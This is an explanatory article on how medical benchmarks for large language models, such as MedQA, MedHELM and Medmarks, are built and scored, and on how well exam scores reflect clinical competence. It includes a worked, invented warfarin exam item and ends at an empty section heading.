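# Medical Benchmarks for Large Language Models: What Clinical Exams, Radiology Tests and Psychiatry Tests Measure

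## How a medical benchmark is built and scored

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare large language models on medical work. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. A benchmark's tasks may be exam questions, written patient cases, X-rays or mock hospital records. Every model is given the same tasks under the same rules, so others can recompute and compare the scores. The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In 2020 the best system answered 37% of them correctly, and by 2026 more than a dozen models scored above 95%. How well such scores reflect a model's performance in patient care is disputed.

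### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is made up of items. Each item is one question, case or image, together with its reference answer or scoring criteria. Many text items contain a vignette, a short patient case in which the test's writer has already selected the relevant facts.

Each item has a reference standard, meaning the answer treated as correct and the procedure that established it. These procedures vary widely in rigour. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) places diagnosis codes already in patients' charts at one end of the range and the consensus of an expert panel at the other. An exam question comes with the examiners' answer key, but a discharge summary has no single correct text, so graders have to judge it on several criteria.

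The model receives a prompt, which consists of the item and instructions on how to answer. The prompt's wording can affect the score, and so can technical settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, using the same prompt and a temperature of zero for all of them. They also recorded the exact model version behind every answer, because providers update hosted models without notice. The same input can still produce different output from one run to the next, so McKinney and colleagues advise repeated runs.

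A scoring rule then turns the output into a mark. In the version of MedQA on the Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* page, each of 1,000 items earns 1 for an exact match with the answer key and 0 for anything else. The choice of rule can affect the score more than the choice of model. LiveClin, a benchmark that follows a patient from first assessment to follow-up, credits a case only if the model gets every question about it right. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sage-Med* that their own model, Sage-Med-Preview, answered 84.8% of the questions correctly but got every question right in 47.5% of the cases.

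The reported score is usually the average mark. When an average pools questions from several benchmarks, larger test sets count for more. Nananukul and Kejriwal's overall figure pools 3,076 questions from four benchmarks, with 41% from MedQA and 16% from PubMedQA because MedQA's test set is larger.

Multiple choice is the oldest kind of medical benchmark and the easiest to score. In a second kind, the model writes a free answer, such as a reply to a worried patient, and physicians or another language model grade it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In image benchmarks, the model receives a scan or photograph and must answer a question about it, write the report, or draw a box around the abnormality. The box is scored by how much it overlaps the expert's box. In simulated consultations, the model must gather the facts by questioning a human actor or a second language model that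 has been given the vignette. McKinney and colleagues note that these simulated patients also need to be validated. In record-based tasks, the model reads a long chart or retrieves what it needs from a mock electronic record system.

### MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA

Three datasets have dominated multiple-choice medical benchmarks. Jin, Pan and colleagues built one of them, MedQA, from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). They collected real and mock exam questions from public websites. After removing duplicates, they randomly split the 12,723 English questions into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. A "MedQA score" normally refers to the test questions. To stay within fair use, the team shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option from each US question, leaving four. Where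 the original had five options, this raises the expected score for random guessing from 20% to 25%. In a sample of 100 US questions, 98 described a patient and two asked for an isolated fact.

MedMCQA is much larger and mostly tests single facts. It has more than 194,000 questions from AIIMS and NEET-PG, two Indian entrance exams, covering 21 subjects and about 2,400 topics. The answers to its official test set are not public, so researchers commonly use other parts of the dataset. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a sample of 1,000 questions, while *SAGE* (2026), a paper on generating medical training questions, used a set of 4,183. MedMCQA scores from different papers may therefore be based on different questions.

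In PubMedQA, which has little to do with patients, a model reads the abstract of a published study and answers the study's research question with yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 of the collection's 211,000 items, and 500 of those 1,000 form the test set. PubMedQA seems to test a different skill from other medical benchmarks. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, compared how benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. MedQA's average correlation with the other medical benchmarks was 0.81, and PubMedQA's was 0.48.

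### One item, from vignette to mark

The following item is invented, but it has the build of a MedQA question.

> A 67-year-old woman comes to the clinic because of two days of nosebleeds and easy bruising. She has atrial fibrillation and has taken the same dose of warfarin for three years. Six days ago she began trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary tract infection. Her temperature is 36.8 °C, pulse 78/min and blood pressure 128/76 mm Hg. Her platelet count is 240,000/mm³ and her INR is 6.4; a month ago her INR was 2.5. Which of the following best explains the change in her INR?
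>
> (A) Increased absorption of warfarin from the gut
> (B) Immune destruction of platelets
> (C) Slower breakdown of warfarin in the liver
> (D) Increased intake of vitamin K

The correct answer is C. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots; a value of 6.4 means a serious risk of bleeding. The reader has to notice that the antibiotic is the only thing that changed, then recall that it blocks a liver enzyme that clears warfarin, so warfarin builds up. The distractors are wrong because the gut already absorbs nearly all of a warfarin dose, the platelet count is normal, and extra vitamin K would lower the INR. The original exam may have had a fifth option, such as "Reduced excretion of warfarin by the kidneys", that was randomly deleted. The vignette mentions the antibiotic, so the reader doesn't have to ask the patient whether she has taken anything new.

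The tester now adds an instruction about how to format the answer. For the *MedQA* leaderboard, a public ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, each model had to give its choice as the word "Answer" followed by the letter. Suppose a model writes three sentences about warfarin and ends with "Answer: C". A script extracts the letter, compares it with the key and records a 1. A model that wrongly blamed the patient's kidneys in its reasoning but still chose C would also get a 1. Choosing B or D would get a 0, however much harm the mistake might do in a clinic. A model that explained the interaction perfectly but left out the letter could also get a 0 if the script were strict enough. Command R+, a model from the company Cohere, often failed to follow Vals AI's format. The testers wrote extra code to catch its answers and checked others by hand, but it still scored 2.65% on the leaderboard.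 Guessing would have earned about 25%, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot explain the score.

The standard test set has 1,273 items, so each correct answer adds about 0.08 percentage points to the score. A model that answers 1,205 correctly scores 94.7%.

### From failing the exam to passing it

The first MedQA results were poor. The best system in 2020 combined a search engine over 18 medical textbooks with BioBERT-Large, a language model trained on biomedical papers, and scored 36.7%. A search engine alone scored 36.1%. Jin and colleagues gave no human baseline (people's score on the same questions), reasoning that the best students get almost everything right and the weakest fail. Later work has used 60% as the passing mark and 87% as the expert score.

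In 2022 the best result from a model with extra training on the task was 50.3%. The same year Codex, a general-purpose OpenAI model closely related to GPT-3.5, reached 60.2% after seeing five worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 itself scored 58.5% in Vals AI's run, close to the pass mark. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.1%, and Med-PaLM 2, Google's second Med-PaLM model for medical questions, scored 86.5%. In about a year, the best result rose from just above the pass mark to within a point of the expert figure.

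### Saturation

Scores have had little room to rise since then. Nananukul and Kejriwal's best results on the full MedQA test set, from September 2026, are 94.7% for both Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Models have scored higher on other selections of MedQA questions. In Vals AI's list of April 2026, OpenAI's o1 is first at 96.5%, followed by GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.4%. The highest score comes from a *Nature Medicine* study of June 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97.4% of 500 questions correctly, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. None of these three evaluations includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

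A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates models. MedQA is an example. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and after sixteen months of newer models it still led Vals AI's MedQA ranking, where thirteen models score within 1.3 points of one another. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new releases. Saturation occurs because many questions don't distinguish between models. Across the four benchmarks in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, all twelve models in the main comparison, including one small enough to run on a laptop, answered the same 47% of questions correctly and missed the same 3.5%.

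Of the other two datasets, MedMCQA has a best 2026 score of 83.8%, against an expert figure of 90%. PubMedQA scores have hardly changed, from 81.2% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 81.6% for Qwen 3.7 Plus in 2026. Like MedQA, PubMedQA does not separate models well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 77.8% on it, while the far larger DeepSeek V4 Pro of 2026 scored 76.0%. Nananukul and Kejriwal call only MedQA saturated, which is right if the ceiling is 100%. But the choice between "yes" and "maybe" in PubMedQA may often be debatable, in which case its practical ceiling could be not far above 80%.

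Models still have room to improve on harder tests. Hu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 91.9% on the four-option version of MedBullets, a set of board-preparation questions, but only 61.3% on the text questions of MedXpertQA, a harder exam-style set. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a pass rate of 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 41.7%.

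### How much of a difference is chance

The items in a benchmark are a sample from all the questions its builders might have asked. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the size of this sampling error depends on two things: the share of correct answers, *p*, and the number of items, *n*. The standard error of the score is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and about 1.96 times that, in either direction, gives the usual 95% interval. If researchers drew new samples again and again and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate.

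For a model that scores 90% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,273), or 0.0084, and the margin is about 1.6 percentage points. For a model that scores 30% on 50 difficult cases, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 0.065, and the margin is about 13 points, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. Small benchmarks are common in medicine because expert-written cases are expensive. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 97.4% on 500 questions has a margin of about 1.4 points.

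Nananukul and Kejriwal compute such intervals, find that those of their four leading models overlap on every benchmark, and conclude that the data do not distinguish the four. But because all the models answered the same items, a paired comparison can find differences even when the intervals overlap. Suppose model A gets 1,197 MedQA questions right and model B gets 1,177, so that their intervals overlap. If only A got 40 particular questions right and only B got 20 others right, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times between equally good models. McNemar's test can detect such a difference because it uses only the items on which the two models disagree.

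The formula covers nothing except the draw of the items. It takes no account of the prompt, the settings or the script that reads the answers, or of leaked questions, which can raise a score without any gain in skill. Several models have MedQA scores from more than one tester:

| Model | Vals AI, 2,000 questions | *Nature Medicine* study, via TechTarget, 500 questions | Nananukul and Kejriwal, 1,273 questions |
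|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 97.4% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 90.2% | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.4% | – | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.2% | – | 88.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.3% | – | 89.9% |

In half of the rows, the two scores agree within about a point. The five-point gap for Claude Opus 4.6 is too large for sampling error alone. Vals AI ran that model in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and that mode raised the score of the preceding version, Opus 4.5, by 2.7 points. Llama 4 Maverick's two scores differ by 47 points, although sampling error would account for an error of only about two points in each. Neither tester explains the gap, but one obvious possibility is that the model failed to follow the answer format, as Command R+ did.

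## Whether an exam score is evidence of clinical competence

A hospital considering a language model needs to know how well it would handle patients, which a MedQA score doesn't measure directly. People often argue that because doctors must pass a licensing exam before they may practise, a model that passes the same exam must be nearly ready for practice. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference since the 1950s, and their terms help identify where the analogy between models and doctors could fail.

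### Criterion, content and construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out most of these terms. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts an outside outcome. To assess it, a researcher gives people the test, measures the outcome independently in the same people, and calculates the correlation. The tasks in the test are unimportant here. In the paper's example, an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something that matters to the employer.

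*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Beck Depression Inventory as a medical example. The inventory is a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s that measures the severity of depression. Researchers have checked the inventory's criterion validity by comparing scores with diagnoses from structured interviews, and by testing whether answers to its question about suicide predicted later attempts and deaths.

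Content validity is how well a test's items represent the whole field it claims to cover. Test builders are supposed to define the field, then sample from it systematically. The Beck Depression Inventory has fairly good content validity. A 1982 analysis found that it captured six of the nine criteria for depression in the American diagnostic manual of the time. It only partly covered changes in sleep and eating, and it left out agitation.

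A construct is an ability or trait, such as diagnostic reasoning or depression, that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the construct. No single outcome can settle this, because no outcome measures the construct perfectly. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale, but not with the students' career aims, anxiety is the better explanation. Research on the Beck inventory has followed the same logic, for instance by comparing depressed inpatients' answers with the results of a hormone test.

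In *Validity* (1987), Messick argued that construct validity is the only type of validity, and that criterion and content studies provide evidence for it. The US National Assessment Governing Board has quoted his 1989 definition of validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. On this view, anyone who calls a test valid must say what it is valid for. A MedQA score could be good evidence that a model knows pharmacology but poor evidence that it can run a clinic. Even a test with broad coverage has this problem. Messick wrote, in a passage that *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes, that content evidence shows that a test is relevant and representative but gives no direct support for inferences from its scores.

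### Miller's pyramid

Medical educators have their own scheme for how close an assessment comes to real practice. Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, arranged clinical ability in a pyramid with four levels. The warfarin case from the previous section can illustrate all of them:

- **Knows:** the doctor can state that the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin.
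- **Knows how:** given the written case, the doctor works out that the antibiotic explains the abnormal clotting test.
- **Shows how:** in an exam with a patient actor, the doctor asks about new medicines, discovers the antibiotic and explains what to do.
- **Does:** the doctor catches the interaction on an ordinary working day, with a patient who has forgotten the antibiotic's name.

Miller held that no single method could assess medical practice and that each level of his pyramid needs its own methods, according to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016).

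Written exams test the lower two levels of Miller's pyramid. NUS Medicine's *Miller's Pyramid of Assessment* gives a multiple-choice exam as the example for "knows", and working from a patient scenario to a cause or a first management plan as the example for "knows how". MedMCQA mostly tests single facts, so it belongs at "knows". Nearly all MedQA questions describe a patient, so MedQA mostly tests "knows how", although a doctor in a clinic doesn't get four options to choose from. Simulated consultations test "shows how", and only studies of models working with patients can test "does". Medical schools have also had trouble assessing that level. *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) describes workplace assessment as largely uncharted when Miller proposed the pyramid.

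St Emlyn's *Assessment framework* points out that, for medical trainees, a test at a higher level isn't automatically a better one. The same applies to benchmarks, since a simulated consultation with an unconvincing patient may reveal less about a model than a well-written exam.

### The argument from doctors to models

Written out in full, the analogy between doctors and models has three premises:

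1. Doctors with higher exam scores give better care.
2. The reason is that doctors who know more also tend to be better at other things, such as taking a history or examining a patient, which medical schools and hospitals teach and test separately.
3. Knowledge goes together with those other skills in language models too.

Doctors who score higher on licensing exams have somewhat better patient outcomes. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) studied doctors in the United States who had graduated from foreign medical schools. Those with lower exam scores had higher death rates among their patients about a decade later.

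*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Pennsylvania hospital records from 2017 to 2019, collected by Norcini's group, to separate physicians' contribution to mortality from hospitals'. It covered 150,907 patients with a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or stroke, treated by 1,744 physicians. After adjustment for the patients' age, other illnesses and similar factors, each standard deviation increase in a physician's score was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (95% interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is about 16 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. Physicians accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality and hospitals for 12%. Patients of foreign medical school graduates had 17% lower odds of death than patients of US graduates, a bigger difference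 than that associated with one standard deviation on the exam. The research came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam and has an interest in the result.

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) examined a different test, which American internists take after their hospital training. The study followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays and adjusted for differences between hospitals. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter had 8.0% lower seven-day mortality and 9.3% fewer seven-day readmissions than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. At 30 days, mortality was 3.5% lower and readmissions no longer differed significantly. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which sets the exam, said one can "draw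 a straight line" from good exam performance to good outcomes (ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths*, 2024). That claim is too strong for an observational study, because researchers cannot randomly assign patients to high- and low-scoring doctors. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* discusses the same difficulty. It found that poor results on two postgraduate exams predicted later disciplinary sanctions.

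The doctors in these studies had all qualified, so the studies compare adequate scores with excellent ones. The association might be stronger if people who failed were also allowed to treat patients. But the studies also include nobody who had a doctor's knowledge without a doctor's training, which is the case that resembles a language model.

It is less clear why higher scores go with better outcomes. Britain, at least, does not license doctors on knowledge alone. Its Medical Licensing Assessment has a multiple-choice knowledge test and a separate assessment of clinical and professional skills (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Benchmarks*). If exam scores were mainly a sign of such skills, they should agree with the judgments of supervisors who watch young doctors at work. American training programmes record those judgments as "milestone" ratings, which agree poorly with exam scores.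 *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review, describes a family medicine study in which licensing scores predicted later exam scores but did not correlate with milestone ratings. Researchers in Pittsburgh found that licensing scores did not predict the ratings of trainee paediatricians either (*Pediatric residency milestone performance*). In Gray and colleagues' data, the milestone ratings predicted none of the patient outcomes.

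These results leave the second premise in doubt. Perhaps the ratings are bad. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is meant to check, and a busy supervisor's rating could easily be such a criterion. Or knowledge may help patients directly, as when a doctor remembers a drug interaction and prevents a bleed. That would be encouraging for language models, which have a great deal of knowledge. But every doctor in Gray and colleagues' study had completed a residency, so the study is evidence that more knowledge helps people who can already examine a patient and notice when someone looks ill. It doesn't show how much the same knowledge helps without those abilities.

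The premise about models has the least support. Sun and colleagues imagine a medical practice that shortlists a "Dr. Alex Ivy", or Dr. A.I., for a junior doctor post because of excellent licensing results. A human applicant who can solve the warfarin question on paper has almost certainly learned to ask patients what medicines they take, but the practice would have to check whether a model does this. Sun and colleagues warn that constructs developed for people may not fully apply to AI. They cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 passed the Japanese licensing exam, but language models sometimes picked "prohibited" options, which doctors should strictly avoid, and the overall score did not reveal those errors.

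### MedQA scores and patient records

Alaa and colleagues tested the link in models directly, by comparing MedQA results with results on hospital records. They took the correct answer to each MedQA question, classified it as a drug or a diagnosis, and looked up its standard medical code. They then searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten progress notes in which a physician had entered the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". A question with the answer "pulmonary embolism", for example, would be paired with ten patients whose physicians had written down pulmonary embolism. The models answered the exam questions and also tried to reach the physicians' decisions in the matched cases. The main measure was

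α = P(correct on the real case | correct on MedQA)

The value α is the model's accuracy on the records that match the exam questions it got right. Alaa and colleagues expected α to approach 1 if MedQA predicted real-world performance perfectly.

GPT-4 answered 71% of the MedQA questions correctly but only 28% of the record cases. Its α was 0.29, meaning that when it had answered an exam question correctly, it got the matching patients right 29% of the time. Knowing that it had answered the exam question correctly would therefore hardly help anyone predict how it would do on the patient. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, scored lower on the exam (54%) but much higher on the records (48%), with an α of 0.56. Alaa and colleagues point out that α is little higher than overall accuracy on the records, and they conclude that correct benchmark answers don't strongly predict clinical performance.

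That comparison makes the link look weaker than it is, because overall accuracy on the records already includes the cases that match correct exam answers. It is more informative to compare α with accuracy on the cases that match *wrong* exam answers, which can be called β. If *m* is a model's accuracy on MedQA and *r* its accuracy on all the matched records, then

*r* = *m*α + (1 − *m*)β, and so β = (*r* − *m*α) / (1 − *m*)

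For GPT-4, β is (0.28 − 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.29, or about 0.26. For Llama 3, it is (0.48 − 0.54 × 0.56) / 0.46, or about 0.39. The last column of the table gives β for all seven models, calculated from Alaa and colleagues' rounded figures, assuming that each row covers one set of questions.

| Model | MedQA (*m*) | Records (*r*) | Records, exam answer right (α) | Records, exam answer wrong (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
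| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Five of the seven models were at least 17 points more accurate on the records when they had answered the exam question correctly. For those models, a correct exam answer helped predict accuracy on the matching patients, though part of the difference may arise only because some diseases are easy to recognise both in exams and on wards. GPT-4's exam answers were almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the matching patients.

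Buyers and developers mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and MedQA was a poor guide to how these models compared on the records. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between accuracy on the exam and accuracy on the records as modest, but across the seven models in their table it is about −0.06. Llama 3 was the best model on the records and the second worst on the exam. But seven models are too few to establish whether the two accuracies are correlated, because the 95% interval around that figure runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7.

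The experiment has other weaknesses, and Alaa and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. GPT-4 often gave no response to the real notes, but they don't report how often or how they scored those cases. If they counted non-responses as errors and GPT-4 had failed to respond to 40% of the cases, its accuracy on the rest would have been 47%, about the same as Llama 3's. Their text also ranks GPT-4 first on MedQA, although PMY MedLlama scores higher in their table. GPT-4's 71% is well below the 86.1% that other testers had reported for it in 2023, so the set-up may not have suited it.

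The matching is crude, as Alaa and colleagues partly acknowledge. An exam question might ask which drug to start in a newly diagnosed diabetic, while the matched notes could belong to patients who have taken that drug for ten years. The study also treats the physician's decision as the correct answer, though another physician might reasonably have chosen a different drug. Alaa and colleagues give no human baseline, so readers can't tell whether 48% on these notes is poor or close to what a second doctor would score.

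All seven models are now old, and saturation would limit what a repeat of the experiment with current ones could show. The formula above gives α − *r* = (1 − *m*)(α − β), so for a model that scores 95% on MedQA, α can't exceed overall accuracy on the records by more than 0.05, however closely exam and practice are linked. Comparing models would also be hard, because the leading models' MedQA scores hardly differ.

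Alaa and colleagues also checked MedQA's content validity by extracting medical concepts from its vignettes and from real notes, and by sorting both into 15 kinds of clinical task. MedQA covered a range of tasks but leaned towards diagnosis over treatment. The real notes contained far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand. This may partly explain why models did worse on the records, since other research has found that irrelevant details distract models. The comparison doesn't depend on which models the researchers tested, so it is less dated than the accuracy figures.

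### The gap between exam scores and practice scores

A much-cited way to express the problem is as a gap in percentage points. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review by Chang Seok Bang and colleagues at Hallym University in South Korea, screened 3,917 records and identified 39 medical benchmarks. The reviewers classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests, they report, and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. Three results stand behind the lower range:

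- On DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult cases from medical journals, OpenAI's o3-mini named the right diagnosis in 45.8%.
- On HealthBench, where physicians' rubrics are used to grade health conversations, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%.
- On MedAgentBench, which sets tasks in a mock electronic record system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 completed 69.7%.

These models are from 2024 and 2025. Bang and colleagues report that the gap is 39 to 45 points and call exam scores "misleading proxies" for clinical competence.

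The stated gap is questionable because it appears to use only the lowest practice score, as subtracting 45 from 84 and from 90 gives 39 and 45. With the highest practice score, the gap would be 15 to 21 points. The best MedQA score in the review's results table is GPT-4's 78.6%, which is below the 84% to 90% range, while the review's introduction mentions 96% for o1-preview. The best score on a Spanish exam benchmark in the same table is 69.2%, slightly lower than the result on MedAgentBench.

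Even with consistent numbers, subtracting scores on different tests doesn't measure a loss of ability, because the tests may differ in difficulty. Item response theory, a statistical method that Sun and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, makes this easy to see. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty *b*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

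A model with an ability of 2 would answer 88% of items correctly on a test where every item has a difficulty of 0, but 50% on a test where every item has a difficulty of 2, even though its ability is the same. Guessing widens the difference, because it yields about 25% on a four-option exam and close to nothing when the model must name a diagnosis unaided.

According to the review, practising physicians averaged about 20% on DiagnosisArena's cases, less than half of o3-mini's score. The usual expert figure on MedQA is 87%. Subtracting one score from the other, as the review does for models, would give physicians a knowledge-practice gap of 67 points, but this would not show that they are worse at practising medicine than language models. The scores also have different units, since HealthBench's 60% is a share of rubric points and MedAgentBench's 69.7% is a share of completed tasks. Bang and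 colleagues write that the metrics are "not directly comparable" and rate their certainty in comparisons across benchmarks as low, but their conclusions are much firmer than that rating justifies.

A fairer test keeps the cases the same and changes only the format. The review cites one such study, by Johri and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% when it had to get the facts through conversation. It is reasonable to attribute this 19.3-point drop to the format. The drop is much smaller than the review's headline gap, but it is still large and supports the reviewers' broader view that exam scores overstate what models can do in practice.

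### The case for benchmarks

None of these critics wants to abolish benchmarks. Anyone with access to a new model can cheaply run it on MedQA the day it comes out and compare the result with scores from earlier years. A study of clinical usefulness usually requires a health system to build the model into its work, which, as Alaa and colleagues note, most researchers can't arrange. By the time such a study is finished, the developer may have replaced the model. Simulated consultations are easier to organise, but they are also constructed tests, and researchers still have to show what their scores predict.

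A low benchmark score is stronger evidence that a model is clinically incompetent than a high score is that it is competent. A system that answers 37% of licensing questions correctly, as the best one did in 2020, lacks knowledge that a doctor needs, provided that the testers have checked for formatting errors. A score of 95% removes that objection, but not the other objections to treating the model as clinically competent.

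The larger problem is that researchers rarely check benchmark scores against patient data. A review cited by Bang and colleagues found that only 5% of 761 evaluations of language models in medicine had used data from real patient care. Alaa and colleagues propose that each hospital run models on a public benchmark and on its own records, then publish how well the benchmark scores predicted performance on the records, without releasing any patient data. They would test newer collections such as MedHELM the same way, even though these already contain real clinical data. Researchers could then rank benchmarks by how well they predict performance, and a hospital could choose one that had predicted models' accuracy on patients like its own.

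## Which tasks, specialties and levels a benchmark covers

A hospital may want a model to draft discharge letters, sort referrals or answer patients' messages. MedQA tests none of these tasks, so it has poor content validity for that hospital, even if it covers exam medicine well. Researchers have widened benchmark coverage in two ways. A multi-task benchmark samples different kinds of work, such as diagnosis, note-writing and billing. A multi-level benchmark tests one field with tasks that get progressively closer to practice, for example starting with questions about a guideline and moving on to a real patient's blood results.

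### MedHELM and its map of medical work

MedHELM, from Stanford University, is a multi-task benchmark built on a taxonomy, a sorted list of health care tasks. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) took their first list of tasks from a review of published evaluations. With one clinician's help, they arranged it into 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and five categories. In a half-hour survey, 29 clinicians from 14 specialties and four institutions put 96.7% of the subcategories into the intended category and rated the list 4.21 out of 5 for completeness. The team used the clinicians' 107 comments to revise the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

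The survey is good evidence that the categories make sense to clinicians, but weaker evidence that the taxonomy represents medical work, because nobody measured how often people do each task or how much harm a mistake would cause. The first list came from what researchers had already chosen to study. The raters were clinicians, although the taxonomy assigns one of its five categories to administrators, office staff and billing specialists.

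The team then found or built 37 benchmarks, at least one for each subcategory. Nineteen already existed, five came from datasets not previously used as benchmarks, and 13 were new. Anyone can download 16 of the 37, seven require approval, and the other 14 are private. The private ones include sets made from Stanford's own records, counselling material from India and care plans from Nigeria. Keeping items private makes them less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders who submit a model for scoring can't read the questions or check the answers.

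Bedi and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025: DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, and Llama 3.3.

| Category | Example of a task | Benchmarks | Lowest and highest model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Check for drug interactions | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Clinical note generation | Write a discharge summary | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
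| Patient communication and education | Draft a reply to a patient | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Medical research assistance | Match patients to a trial | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | Generate billing codes | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

The note-writing and administrative benchmarks use different scoring rules, so their results don't necessarily show that models write well and administer badly. In all six note-writing benchmarks, three language models grade each note for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and their average ratings for clarity were at least 4.7 out of 5. The five administrative benchmarks compare the output with a key and give no marks for clarity. Scores also vary widely among the administrative tasks. The nine models scored between 0.19 and 0.35 on assigning billing codes, and between 0.78 and 0.91 on one of the referral tasks. Their other very low scores were for calculating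 medical values from notes (0.11 to 0.35) and for writing database queries (0.07 to 0.32). The models seem weakest at tasks that need an exact number, code or query, whichever category the task belongs to.

### Medmarks

Only some of MedHELM's data are public, so outsiders can't rerun the whole suite. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 benchmarks that anyone can download and tests 61 models on them in 71 configurations. One part of Medmarks has answers that a script can check. The other part has open-ended answers, which other language models grade.

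The May 2026 ranking differs greatly between the checkable and the open-ended tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones, where GPT-5.2 came first. Baichuan M3, a Chinese model trained for medicine, came eighth on the checkable tasks and third on the open-ended ones. The ranking predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2.

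Six of the thirty benchmarks in Medmarks are sets of exam questions: MedQA, MedMCQA, a Spanish licensing exam in English translation, two sets of board-style questions and the health questions from a general knowledge test. Kim and Yoon collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models and found that scores on such question sets correlate more strongly with one another than with clinical performance, where the correlation was 0.59. A seventh exam would therefore add little new information, but it would give exam knowledge more weight in the total score. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that most Medmarks tasks consist of a single question and answer, that all are text-only, and that few test safety or bias.

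### Averages, win rates and weights

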